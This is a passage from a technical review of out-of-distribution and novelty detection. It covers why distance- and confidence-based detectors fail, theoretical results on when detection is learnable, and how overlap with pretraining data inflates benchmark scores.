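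In a second experiment, Feeney and colleagues tested whether the text file helps. A new object is trivial to detect in the file because its name has never occurred before, so they hid unfamiliar names and tested only changes to the gameplay, including characters that help or rob the player. A small network predicted 26 variables from the previous five steps, and its error was the novelty score. It reached an AUROC of 81.5% for whole episodes, while the autoencoder reached 81.6% from the images alone. Adding the two scores gave 85.2%. With access to most of the world state, novelty is therefore easy to detect when a lookup of names is the right dissimilarity function, but much less easy when the change is in how things behave.

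### Do detectors ask the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better tuning cannot fix such failures, because neither feature-space distance nor classifier confidence measures whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Distance measures whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence measures whether one familiar label fits much better than the others.

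A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was then given dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. This is feature collapse, which happened because the task did not require the network to tell cats from dogs.

Classifier confidence fails as a measure of novelty in two ways. It is low on familiar images with several objects, and the AUROC for separating these from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6. It can also be high on new images, and confidence-based detectors performed at about chance on pictures of striped textures.

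Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the error is unavoidable. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector couldn't train on the novel ones. They treated this classifier's error as the minimum for any method that uses those features. On ImageNet-OOD, the minimum was still more than 5% for the largest encoder, a version of DINOv2.

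That estimate is less firm than they suggest, because a linear classifier isn't the best possible detector. If the familiar features form a ball and the novel ones form a shell around it, no flat boundary separates them, but distance from the centre does so perfectly. The estimate measures how hard the features are to separate with a flat boundary, so the true minimum could be lower.

Their second finding does not depend on that assumption. Reducing the features to between 32 and 256 directions, chosen with knowledge of the novel images, raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But the directions that helped with one collection of novel images hurt with others. For one network, the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. So no single distance was best, even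 for one encoder and one set of familiar data.

Giving the network examples of novelties during training helps only if later novelties resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class for "anything else". It assigned bottles and cans to the third class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

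The argument is strongest against claims that a detector can find any new class, and weaker against the framework's definition, which doesn't depend on where an input came from. A photograph from an unfamiliar website can be nearly identical to a recorded one, and then it isn't novel under the minimum rule. One of Li and colleagues' own examples has the same problem. They took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another and counted sentence pairs from a second collection, SNLI, as novel. The confidence-based detectors missed over 95% of these pairs, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the pairs are familiar by the standard of class labels.

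Li and colleagues instead want to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This may be the right goal, but like the density ratios that Le Lan and Dinh prefer, the estimate depends on how novelties are distributed. An agent with only familiar data doesn't know that distribution, so it has to make an assumption about it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that representative examples of novelties are often unobtainable, for instance in autonomous driving, where the surprises differ each time.

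### What an agent can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, make this limit precise. Their paper extends a conference paper from 2022, "Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?". The learner gets a sample of familiar data with labels. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from a novel source that the learner has never observed. For a detection rule h, the expected error is

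R(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on novel ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel sources under consideration. Since α is unknown, the algorithm also has to do this for every α.

Their first impossibility result applies when familiar and novel data overlap. Suppose that one kind of input makes up 10% of the familiar data and half of the novel data, and that the rest is easy to tell apart. A detection rule must either accept this kind of input as familiar or flag it as novel. If 1% of all inputs are novel, accepting it causes errors on 0.5% of inputs, and flagging it causes errors on 9.9%. If 90% are novel, accepting it causes errors on 45%, and flagging it causes errors on 1%. No algorithm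 can pick the better rule in both cases, however much familiar data it trains on, because those data don't show how common novel inputs are.

The problem can remain even if the sources never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that it does for any family of rules with limited flexibility (finite VC dimension), which generally includes neural networks of a fixed size, unless each rule accepts only finitely many inputs as familiar. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that it remains even with no limit on the rules, and even if the number of examples needed may differ from case to case. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many sources. If the recorded values lie between 0 and 1, for example, the familiar source may fill the whole interval or leave small gaps between those values, where the novelties lie.

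Detection becomes learnable if the novel inputs are always more than some distance τ from the familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if no novel source compatible with the sample could have produced it. Under this assumption, it accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a recorded one, which is the framework's minimum rule with δ = τ. The rule never misses a novel input, and its false positives become rarer as more familiar inputs are recorded. Fang and colleagues report that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues is also consistent in this setting, provided that the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region and the familiar classes are learnable.

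Garov and Chaudhuri also need a limit on the size of the familiar region to say in advance how many examples are enough. Even then, the number can be enormous. The region can be divided into cubes small enough that any two points in the same cube are within τ of each other. If it is ten cubes wide in each of ten dimensions, it contains ten billion cubes, and the agent may need an example from most of them. Far fewer examples would be enough if the features varied in only a few independent ways.

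Fang and colleagues also prove that a large enough fully connected network can learn detection for non-overlapping sources if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs formally meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits. A guarantee for every source over all of them could require a comparably large number of examples.

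An agent that has only familiar data must get τ from another source, because a percentile of familiar scores doesn't supply it. The separation between familiar and novel inputs must also hold in the space where the agent measures distance, and it did not for Li and colleagues' cats and dogs. Fang and colleagues call the theory of novelties that resemble familiar inputs an open question.

### Large encoders and their pretraining data

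These theorems are about the worst case, and large pretrained encoders do much better on many tests. For example, Barkley and colleagues reported an AUROC of 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. Li and colleagues agree that scale helps, because a larger model trained on more varied data learns more features that might distinguish a novelty. But across twelve models, they found that the unavoidable part of the error on ImageNet-OOD shrank very slowly with scale, and that the best of six detectors performed well below what the features allowed.

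Another reason for caution about the high scores is that an encoder trained on a huge collection of internet photographs has almost certainly processed many pictures of ships, frogs, horses and the other common things in CIFAR-10. The test treats these things as novel because the detector's record contains only CIFAR-100. But if pretraining counts as part of the agent's experience, ships are familiar, and a detector that flags them is wrong by the framework's definition.

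ImageNet-OOD has the same problem, but worse. Its photographs come from ImageNet-21K, so any encoder pretrained on that collection was probably trained on the test images and their labels. Several of the encoders that did best with Mahalanobis distances in Müller and Hein's comparison had this pretraining. Yang and colleagues avoided the overlap by using only networks trained on the 1,000 familiar classes, which may partly explain why their AUROCs were so much lower.

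How much the overlap matters depends on the use. A warehouse robot with a fixed list of products has to notice anything that isn't on the list, and it helps if the encoder already represents other common objects well. The scores are less informative about a product that nobody had made when the pretraining data were collected. Measuring the effect of the overlap would require training the same encoder twice, with and without the test classes, which takes a lot of compute for the largest models.

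Overlap with the pretraining data doesn't guarantee that a detector will succeed either. The stray ImageNet images that Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed mostly show things that probably appeared in a large encoder's pretraining data, yet even the best detector classified most of them as familiar.
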